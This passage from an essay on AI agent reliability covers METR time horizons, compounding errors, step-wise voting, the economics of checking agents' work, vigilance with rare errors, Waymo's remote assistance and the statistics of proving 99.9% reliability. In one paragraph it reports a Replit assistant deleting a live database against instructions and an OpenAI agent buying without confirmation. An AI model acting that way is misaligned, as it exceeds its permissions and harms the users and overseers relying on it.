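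A reanalysis of METR's data has since persuaded Ord to abandon the constant failure rate, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The reanalysis used a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. For every AI model in the data, the best fit had a falling rate, so the longer an agent had gone without failing, the less likely it was to fail in the next minute. The rate fell even faster for people.

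The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's curve, but its 99% horizon is one twentieth as long. (Drawn through the two points in the worked example, the Weibull curve gives about 6 seconds instead of 15.) Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Differences in task difficulty can make the failure rate fall across tasks even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate throughout each task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the others. It will complete 73% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike, it would then complete 53% of two-hour tasks and 28% of four-hour tasks. It will actually complete 58% and 45%, because most of its successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. The uneven results of METR's GPT-5 agent on tasks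 of similar length showed that METR's tasks do vary in this way.

According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a two-hour task of the same kind once, because the agent has to get through two hours either way. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of the long task than in the first hour of a new attempt, so passing the short task twice is harder, and if the rate rises, passing the short task twice is easier.

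Zhao made this comparison with METR's records, and it did not clearly point to a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data set, it pointed to a rising rate. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao compared only attempts that METR had launched at different times, three of five leading models showed a rising rate. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising rate.

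Zhao also cites a calculation that requiring four successes in four attempts makes the 50% horizon about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, the same requirement would make it four times shorter if the failure rate were constant.

These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a real rise could occur either because mistakes accumulate during a task or because longer tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take to do them suggests. To find out which, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

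### Agents that repeat or repair their mistakes

Sinha and colleagues built a task whose length they could control. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Multiplying a constant accuracy across turns overestimated reliability here, because accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on.

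To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns before asking for the next answer. When they made all the earlier answers correct, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Earlier errors may lead to new ones because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors makes another error more likely.

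The effect disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3's reasoning models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and no more than six for large models that answered without reasoning first. If errors simply compounded, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,750 steps.

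Asking the models to check their own totals had mixed results. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking filled their context windows, and they then failed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, but only because the latest total contained everything the model needed from earlier turns. A customer service agent that could not see the start of the conversation would do worse.

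Agents on realistic tasks have become better at recovering from errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared 31 failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 with 32 by a newer model. The newer agent was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older one often repeated the failed action. Agents still struggled without clear feedback. A coding agent can see that a test has failed, but a customer service agent that refunds the wrong card may see only a confirmation.

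### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to complete a task of more than a million dependent steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). When leading models tried to write out a whole solution, they usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed completely with slightly more.

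At 99.9% accuracy per move, an agent would make about 1,000 mistakes on the way. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had the model make one move at a time. Each call gave it the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked for the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each reply is correct with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

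p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

With p at 99.9%, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a billion and a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of two votes leaves one wrong move in a million and only a 35% chance of a perfect solution. Each extra vote cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so much longer tasks need only slightly larger leads.

Majority voting on whole answers would not work here, because a single call would almost never produce a correct full solution, and two calls would almost never give the same answer. Voting on single moves works because most replies are right and the errors usually differ. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times.

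Some errors repeated in the full run, where the first two replies were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. The system discarded every reply that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, which removed many of the repeated errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the final solution had no mistakes.

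The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer that a program could check exactly, and the position of the disks gave the next call all the information it needed. The researchers wanted to test whether a language model could follow instructions for that long, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle.

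Other work is harder to split. METR builds its tasks so that they do not divide into independent pieces. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can list the steps in advance, and two good programmers might vote for different next steps.

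Like voting on whole answers, voting on steps fails wherever the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong. But it can protect an irreversible step, such as filing Mei Davis's return, because the system acts only on the winning answer, after the vote.

Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way, or would take too much computing to find a split for. They also had agents devise the split themselves, and early results on multiplying large numbers were promising.

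### The dispute over 50% horizons

METR's best-known graph shows 50% horizons, which some critics consider far too low a standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all. Claude Mythos Preview had just reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable, and some commentators worried that AI had become too capable for the test. Marcus answered that there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and more at 95%, and that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether the curves at those levels will keep rising.

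METR replies that the choice of threshold makes little difference to the trend. In its 2025 paper, horizons doubled every 207 days at 50% success and every 204 days at 80%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR expects a similar trend at even higher success rates, though it does not publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports the idea that the growth rate of horizons is easier to measure than their length. Different treatments of the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

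METR's reply is a good answer about how fast agents are improving, but it is less useful for deciding what to delegate today, because the ratio between two horizons stays constant when they grow at the same rate. In Ord's original model, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. With METR's curve in the worked example, it takes about ten. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about four months. At that pace, the delay would be about two years in Ord's model and more than three on METR's curve.

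It is also unclear whether the two trends have stayed parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. Some of that gap may come from the fitted curve, since stray failures on easy tasks push the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. METR tried several other curves, and the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope, which forces horizons at every success rate to grow at the same speed. This fits METR's reply but does not confirm it. The shared slope may have predicted best only because the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each model.

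Other critics think the tasks matter more than the threshold. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that METR itself admits very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent that can recover from its errors on METR's tasks may do much worse on tasks where an error can't be undone, even those shorter than its 80% horizon.

METR's update of November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month by the writer Ramez Naam, used OpenAI's data on its own internal work. In that data, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from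 June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph had predicted. Naam's comparison changes both the tasks and the success rate, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from requiring a higher success rate.

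## Why does the step from 95% to 99.9% decide whether supervision is needed?

An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day will fail about 500 of them if its success rate is 95%, and about 10 if it is 99.9%. If each failure takes a person ten minutes to fix, the first agent creates work for about ten full-time staff, and the second creates less than two hours of work a day. But somebody has to find the failures first. Most failed attempts in the Thinkingbox tests ended normally and looked like finished work, so finding every failure would mean checking all 10,000 tasks. On average, a checker would find one error per 20 tasks from the first agent and one per 1,000 from the second.

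### When a check pays for itself

Suppose it costs c to check one task, an error that gets through costs L, and the checker catches a share d of the errors. If the agent's success rate is p, a check has a probability of (1 − p)d of catching an error, and it saves L when it does. Checking every task therefore pays when

(1 − p)dL > c

If a check costs $2 and catches every error, the break-even value of L is $40 at 95% and $2,000 at 99.9%. Checking all 10,000 tasks costs $20,000 a day. If each error costs $500, that checking prevents $250,000 of daily losses with the 95% agent but only $5,000 with the 99.9% agent. So for errors that cost between $40 and $2,000, checking saves money at 95% but not at 99.9%.

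The formula also shows that checking no longer pays for itself once the success rate exceeds 1 − c/(dL). For the same $2 check, that threshold is 80% if an error costs $10, 99.6% if it costs $500 and 99.996% if it costs $50,000. The threshold depends on the cost of an error, so 99.9% has no special status. Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues made a similar point to the US government in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They expect that agents working alone in critical infrastructure, or where public safety is at stake, will need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%. For a $2 check, 99.999% is the threshold when an error costs $200,000.

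The formula compares checking with not checking, but an agent can lose money either way. Suppose an agent with a 99.9% success rate saves $5 of labor per task, an error costs $50,000 and a checker catches 90% of errors. Without checks, the expected loss is $50 per task. With checks, it falls to $5, but each check costs $2, and the $7 total still exceeds the $5 saving, so the company should not use the agent for this work. A researcher at METR wrote in January 2026 that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. The researcher also warned that halving the number of human interventions may not halve the work, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

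### Drafts, refunds and medication orders

The table applies the formula to three kinds of work. The amounts are assumptions, chosen only to show how much the answers can vary. Another assumption is that the checker catches every error.

| Work | Cost of a check | Average cost of an error | Checking stops paying above | Can someone undo the error? | When does the error come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
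| Draft of an email | $0.50 | $5 | 90% | Yes, until someone sends it | When the sender reads it |
| Refund | $2 | $80 | 97.5% | Often, at some cost | Days later, if at all |
| Medication order | $5 | $20,000 | 99.975% | Not after the patient takes the drug | Possibly after the harm |

Most people read a draft before sending it anyway, so the check adds little work. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why AI coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

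A customer who is refunded too little will probably complain, but one who is refunded too much has no reason to. A company that relies on complaints to find errors will therefore miss some of them and overestimate its agent's success rate. An error can also cost the company more than the refund itself. The Princeton researchers cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

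A company can often reduce the harm an error does more easily than the number of errors. If it holds each refund for an hour, it can cancel a faulty batch as soon as somebody notices the first mistake. The Princeton researchers consider such undo mechanisms especially important when nobody reviews an agent's output. A delay can't help a patient who has already taken the wrong drug, so medication orders have to be checked before the drug is given.

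### What an average success rate hides

Two agents can each succeed on 99% of 10,000 daily tasks and do very different amounts of damage. Suppose each of the first agent's 100 failures costs $10, for a total of $1,000 a day. The second agent has 99 failures that also cost $10 each, but in the hundredth it deletes a customer's records, which costs $100,000 and brings its total to about $101,000. Checking every task at $2 each would cost $20,000 a day, which is worth paying for the second agent but is 20 times what the checks would save for the first. A benchmark that counts only passes and failures would give both agents the same score.

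Rabanser and colleagues mention two real failures of this kind. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They score the severity of violations separately from accuracy, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The worst violation therefore counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas the losses in the example differ by a factor of 10,000. A company deciding what to supervise would do better to use its own estimates of losses in dollars. Aviation regulators set separate targets for different consequences, and the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

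### Why checkers miss rare errors

In practice, a checker tends to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. The discussion so far has assumed that the checker catches every error or a fixed share of them.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that when engineers automate work in factories and aircraft cockpits, they often leave a person to watch for faults. Earlier experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop watching a system closely once it has worked well for a long time. Some managers made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

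Automation also weakens the skills that an operator needs in an emergency. Before plants were automated, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, and may not have controlled the process by hand for months. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but these problems remained.

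Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity more directly by asking people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people became much less accurate when targets were rare. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested experts at work by slipping 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Cancer still appeared in only about 1% of the mammograms they read, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six.

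The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they thought they were treating real patients. Evans and colleagues suggest that people who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and become less willing to call a doubtful image positive.

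The errors of a 99.9% agent are rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), players of a game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Their success depended on how often each particular item appeared. A supervisor could therefore miss the errors of even a 95% agent, because its failures may consist of 50 different mistakes that each occur once in 1,000 tasks.

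Rarity does not always have this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which neither experts nor novices missed more targets when the targets were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy. A $5,000 refund for a water bottle would probably stand out however rare such errors were.

People who check an AI's work usually read text and records, so their detection rates may differ from those of people who search images. Drivers provide some evidence about supervising automation. In many new cars, the software steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that this monotonous job can weaken a driver's attention and that many drivers trust the system too much.

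### Too reliable to watch, not reliable enough to leave

Suppose people checking refunds detected errors at the same rates as the players of the game. With a 95% agent, they would catch 460 of the 500 daily errors and miss 40. With a 99.9% agent, they would catch about three of the ten daily errors and miss seven. The 99.9% agent makes one fiftieth as many errors, but the number that reach customers falls only to about a sixth.

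A checker who spends a minute on each task gets through 480 in an eight-hour day. An agent that is 95% reliable makes 24 errors in those tasks, while one that is 99.9% reliable makes about one error every two days. The checker would notice about one of the second agent's errors every eight working days.

If checkers catch only 27% of errors, an error must cost about $7,400, rather than $2,000, before checking the 99.9% agent's work breaks even. If an error costs $5,000, the agent's ten daily errors cost $50,000. A perfectly alert checker would prevent that entire loss for $20,000, but real checkers would prevent only about $13,500 of it for the same money. The company would lose money by checking every task, but it might not be able to afford the errors either.

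According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven ways to keep people alert, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. The only one that helped was to give searchers occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and they were told whether they were right. They found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A company could copy this by mixing known errors into the checkers' work, which would also measure how many they catch. The company should not make the agent itself fail more often, though. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if designers artificially raise its failure rate.

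Software can do some of the supervision. Bainbridge argued that only an automatic alarm can reliably monitor for unlikely events, although somebody then has to notice when the alarm breaks. A simple program could stop every refund that exceeds the price the customer paid, and it would check the ten-thousandth refund as reliably as the first. Errors that no simple rule can catch would remain.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

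A company can also have the agent complete the tasks it is confident about and pass the rest to people, who do those tasks themselves. This may be better than asking people to check the agent's answers. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer's advice made performance worse, because the operators made each decision themselves anyway and then also had to check the computer's version.

Suppose an agent with a 95% success rate passes on the 2,000 of its 10,000 tasks that it is least confident about. Its success rate on the other 8,000 depends on discrimination, or how well its confidence ratings separate its successes from its failures. The table assumes that the ratings of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

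| Discrimination | Failures avoided by passing on 2,000 tasks | Failures left in the other 8,000 | Success rate on those 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no better than chance) | 100 | 400 | 95.0% |
| 0.75 | 260 | 240 | 97.0% |
| 0.95 | 455 | 45 | 99.4% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 500 | 0 | 100% |

The best agent on Princeton's leaderboard has a discrimination score of 0.75. Under these assumptions, an agent with that score could raise its success rate to 98.2% by declining half of its tasks, but it would have to decline nearly all of them to reach 99.9%. With a score of 0.95, it could reach 99.9% by declining a little more than half.

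An agent's confidence ratings can be right on average without showing which tasks it should hand off. Timing also matters. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents for a rating after each task was over, but an agent that issues refunds would have to judge its chances of success before sending the money.

Handing over tasks keeps the people who receive them in practice, because they regularly see difficult cases. With a score of 0.75, the agent would have failed 13% of the tasks it hands over, compared with 5% of all tasks. But their work is harder, because the agent has taken the easy cases. Nobody looks at the failures that remain among the 8,000 tasks the agent keeps, and these are the failures it was most confident about.

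A company can also use the amount of money at stake to decide which cases to pass to a person, without relying on the agent's estimate of its own abilities. If a wrong refund costs its full amount and a check costs $2, the formula implies that a person should check refunds above $40 when the agent is right 95% of the time, and above $2,000 when it is right 99.9% of the time. This assumes that the agent is equally reliable on large and small refunds. If large orders are more complicated, the limit should be lower.

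### How driverless cars gained their nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress is "a march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy had a flawless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. During his five years at Tesla, his team added perhaps two or three nines, and more were still needed.

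Going from 95% to 99.9% cuts the failure rate by a factor of 50, or 1.7 nines. By Karpathy's rule, that takes as much work as getting from 0% to 98%. The rule is an engineer's impression, and Karpathy applied it to work where failures do serious harm, including software that handles private data. Patel objected that much of the decade went into training cars to recognize their surroundings, which newer AI models can already do. Karpathy was not convinced that the newer models removed so much of the work, but agreed that software is far easier to change and distribute than cars.

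Driverless cars have since driven far enough for their crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo's percentages imply about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The counts include crashes that were other people's fault.

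An independent study by IIHS also found that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo reports. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

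A success rate of 99.9% per ride would be far too low for a driverless taxi service. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, so at that rate more than 400 rides a week would have ended in an injury crash. The actual rate is closer to one injury crash per 150,000 rides, at about ten miles of driving per ride.

### The people behind the cars

Karpathy also suspected that companies still had human drivers but had moved them out of sight, though he admitted he knew nothing about Waymo's operations in particular. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) later reported that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Even if they had been busy every minute of the week, they could have spent less than two minutes on each ride on average, so they could not have been doing most of the driving.

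Waymo says these staff advise the cars but do not steer them, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a car, and only when it has stopped. An investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that practices at other companies vary widely.

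An agent with good discrimination would allow this division of labor. The car drives itself and asks a person for help when it meets something confusing, so nobody has to stay alert through thousands of uneventful miles. This works partly because a car can often slow down or stop while it waits for an answer. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. When failures develop within seconds, a person called in from outside would be too late, so the car has to handle them itself.

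Waymo's crash rates therefore measure the cars and the remote staff together, so we can't tell from them how often a car would have crashed or got stuck without the staff's advice. A company that ran similarly independent cars without remote staff could not expect the same results.

### People make mistakes too

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept human drivers' record. The same complaint applies to other AI systems. If clerks mishandle 3% of refunds and an agent mishandles 1%, keeping the clerks until the agent reaches 99.9% means 200 extra errors in every 10,000 refunds. This comparison assumes that a clerk's error and an agent's error cost the same.

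Human error rates vary enormously between jobs. The drivers in the IIHS comparison had about one police-reportable crash every 246,000 miles, so more than 99.999% of their miles were crash-free by that measure. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in the clinic and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy images. A 99.9% standard would be far too low for driving and out of reach for radiologists. An AI system should be compared with the people who now do the work, on the same tasks and by the same standard.

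Even at the same error rate, AI errors can be worse than human ones because copies of one model share its faults. Suppose 100 clerks each handle 100 tasks a day and independently get 1% of them wrong. On most days they will make between 80 and 120 errors in total, and the company can employ enough people to deal with them. Now suppose a single agent does all 10,000 tasks and has a fault that appears one day in 100 but ruins everything it does that day. It also averages 100 errors a day, but they arrive 10,000 at a time. Researchers at Princeton University point out that agents that use each other's output can spread an error further, because the second agent may accept the first one's mistake as fact.

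But shared errors are easier to detect than scattered ones. Somebody would have to check nearly every task to find most of the clerks' errors, whereas checking a single task would reveal the problem on the day the agent fails completely. Checking a sample of 50 tasks a day would cost $100 at $2 each. If a fault affected 1% of requests, each day's sample would have only a 39% chance of including an affected one.

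Shared faults are also easier to fix. The Tucson.com article *Data* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars handled construction zones. Federal records listed no Waymo incidents involving freeway construction in Phoenix. The fault was serious enough to halt a whole service, but the company could stop every car at once and correct them all with the same software, which is impossible with a city's human drivers.

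## Can a test show that a system is 99.9% reliable?

Before a company stops checking an agent's work, it needs evidence that the agent has reached the required success rate. Suppose it draws tasks at random from the agent's real work, gives the agent one attempt at each, and sees no failures. An agent with success rate R passes n such tests in a row with probability Rⁿ. An agent with a 95% success rate has a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row, so 20 straight successes are weak evidence that an agent's rate is higher than 95%. The chance of passing 59 in a row at that rate is just under 5%. After 59 straight successes, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the agent's success rate is at least 95%, because an agent with a lower rate would pass all 59 less than one time in 20.

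For confidence C, the number of flawless attempts needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The table gives the number of attempts needed for 95% confidence, including tests in which the agent fails once or twice.

| Failures in the test | To show 95% | To show 99% | To show 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

A single failure raises the requirement for 99.9% from 2,995 attempts to 4,742. The company also has to choose the number of attempts and allowed failures in advance. If it plans 2,995 attempts and extends the test to 4,742 only when it sees a failure, an agent at exactly 99.9% gets a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

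These tests reject many good agents. An agent that succeeds 99.95% of the time fails half as often as the standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 attempts without a failure. To give that agent a nearly 80% chance of passing, the company would need to run about 20,000 attempts and allow up to 12 failures.

An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day needs only two days to make 20,000 attempts. It is harder to make the attempts independent, grade them correctly and draw them from the right population.

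### Why 3,000 attempts may count as 150

A benchmark team could reach 3,000 attempts by running each of 150 tasks 20 times. Suppose the agent always fails on 1% of the tasks in the wider population and always succeeds on the rest. A random sample of 150 tasks has a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) of including none that the agent fails, in which case all 3,000 attempts will succeed. A sample of 3,000 different tasks would almost certainly include some failures. If failures may be concentrated in this way, a perfect score on the 150 tasks supports a claim of only 98% reliability for the wider population, however often the team repeats them.

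Real agents are usually less extreme. If half of the variance in results comes from differences between tasks, the 3,000 attempts measure the wider success rate about as precisely as 286 independent ones, according to Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula. Using 3,000 different tasks may not solve the problem, because tasks written from the same 50 templates may share faults.

The repeated runs can support a narrower claim about the tested reports. If a company produces the same 150 reports every week, 3,000 successes show with 95% confidence that the agent's average success rate on those reports is at least 99.9%. They don't show this for any particular report, because 20 successes on one report show only that its success rate is at least 86%, at the same confidence level.

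Attempts made on the same day can also share a fault. An agent might work perfectly on most days but get everything wrong on one day in 100. A test of 4,742 requests in one day would miss the problem 99% of the time. By the same formula, the company would need 299 good days in a row to rule out such a fault with 95% confidence.

### Wrong answer keys

If a test grades 2% of its tasks wrongly, a perfect agent may score 98%. On 3,000 tasks, the perfect agent would seem to fail 60, while an agent with a true success rate of 99.9% would seem to fail about 63. Someone could recheck those 63 results by hand and find the three real failures. But a grader can also pass bad work, and someone would have to recheck the successes to find those errors. If the grader misses half of all failures, a perfect score on 2,995 tasks supports a claim of only 99.8% reliability.

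Developers often stop using a benchmark once models score around 95%, on the assumption that most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They took 15 older benchmarks, most of them easy, and sampled questions from the larger ones. They ran several leading models on every question and inspected each question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers in the benchmarks and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One problem described ten cattle stalls and then divided new cows among twenty.

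The researchers took 300 grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. Those 27 problems are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 5%. Cleaning the questions eliminated about half of the models' errors on GSM8K and three quarters of those on SVAMP, another set of word problems.

The errors that remained after cleaning were real. OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, made no mistakes on ten of the 15 cleaned sets, but it missed two of the 274 remaining GSM8K problems and five of 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to. One of these questions asked what "it" meant in a sentence about someone who regrets stirring coffee with a pen because "it got full of ink". Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee.

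Some errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. A random test might not include any problems like these, but a user who often needs to solve them would find the fault quickly.

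The cleaned sets are too small to establish very high reliability. One has 100 questions, so even a perfect score supports a claim of only 97% reliability. The cleaning method also misses a bad question if every model gives the answer in the key.

Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, but faulty grading still distorts the scores of newer ones. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. On one, they kept 49 of the 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Its score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but they had cut the set from 202 questions to 116, so those two scores are not directly comparable. One automatic grader had given no credit for P/(3√6) because its answer key gave the equivalent √6P/18.

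For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had marked all of Sol's attempts wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The highest corrected score on any of the six benchmarks was 94.6%. Ansari and colleagues call these benchmarks nearly saturated, which is fair for comparing what models can do, but a model that scores 94.6% still gets about one question in 19 wrong.

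Models can help find the faulty labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* studies how well models identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. A panel of models flagged suspicious labels among 4,917 items, and human experts decided which to change. On the 211 items with new labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost five. If it had memorized the old labels, the corrections would have lowered its score.

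### Why METR publishes no 99% time horizon

One METR researcher says that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. If the tasks were too similar, the test might omit the kind that the agent would fail in real use. METR's original suite had only about 170 tasks across all lengths. The estimate of 300 is close to the 299 flawless attempts in the table, and by the same arithmetic, a 99.9% horizon would require about 3,000 tasks per band.

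The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If broken tasks kept every model from scoring above 98%, METR would have to estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks would need to be very short, and that very short tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably.

### Software too reliable to test

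Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

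Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the test enough, because the most frequent bugs tend to appear early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and estimated that the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

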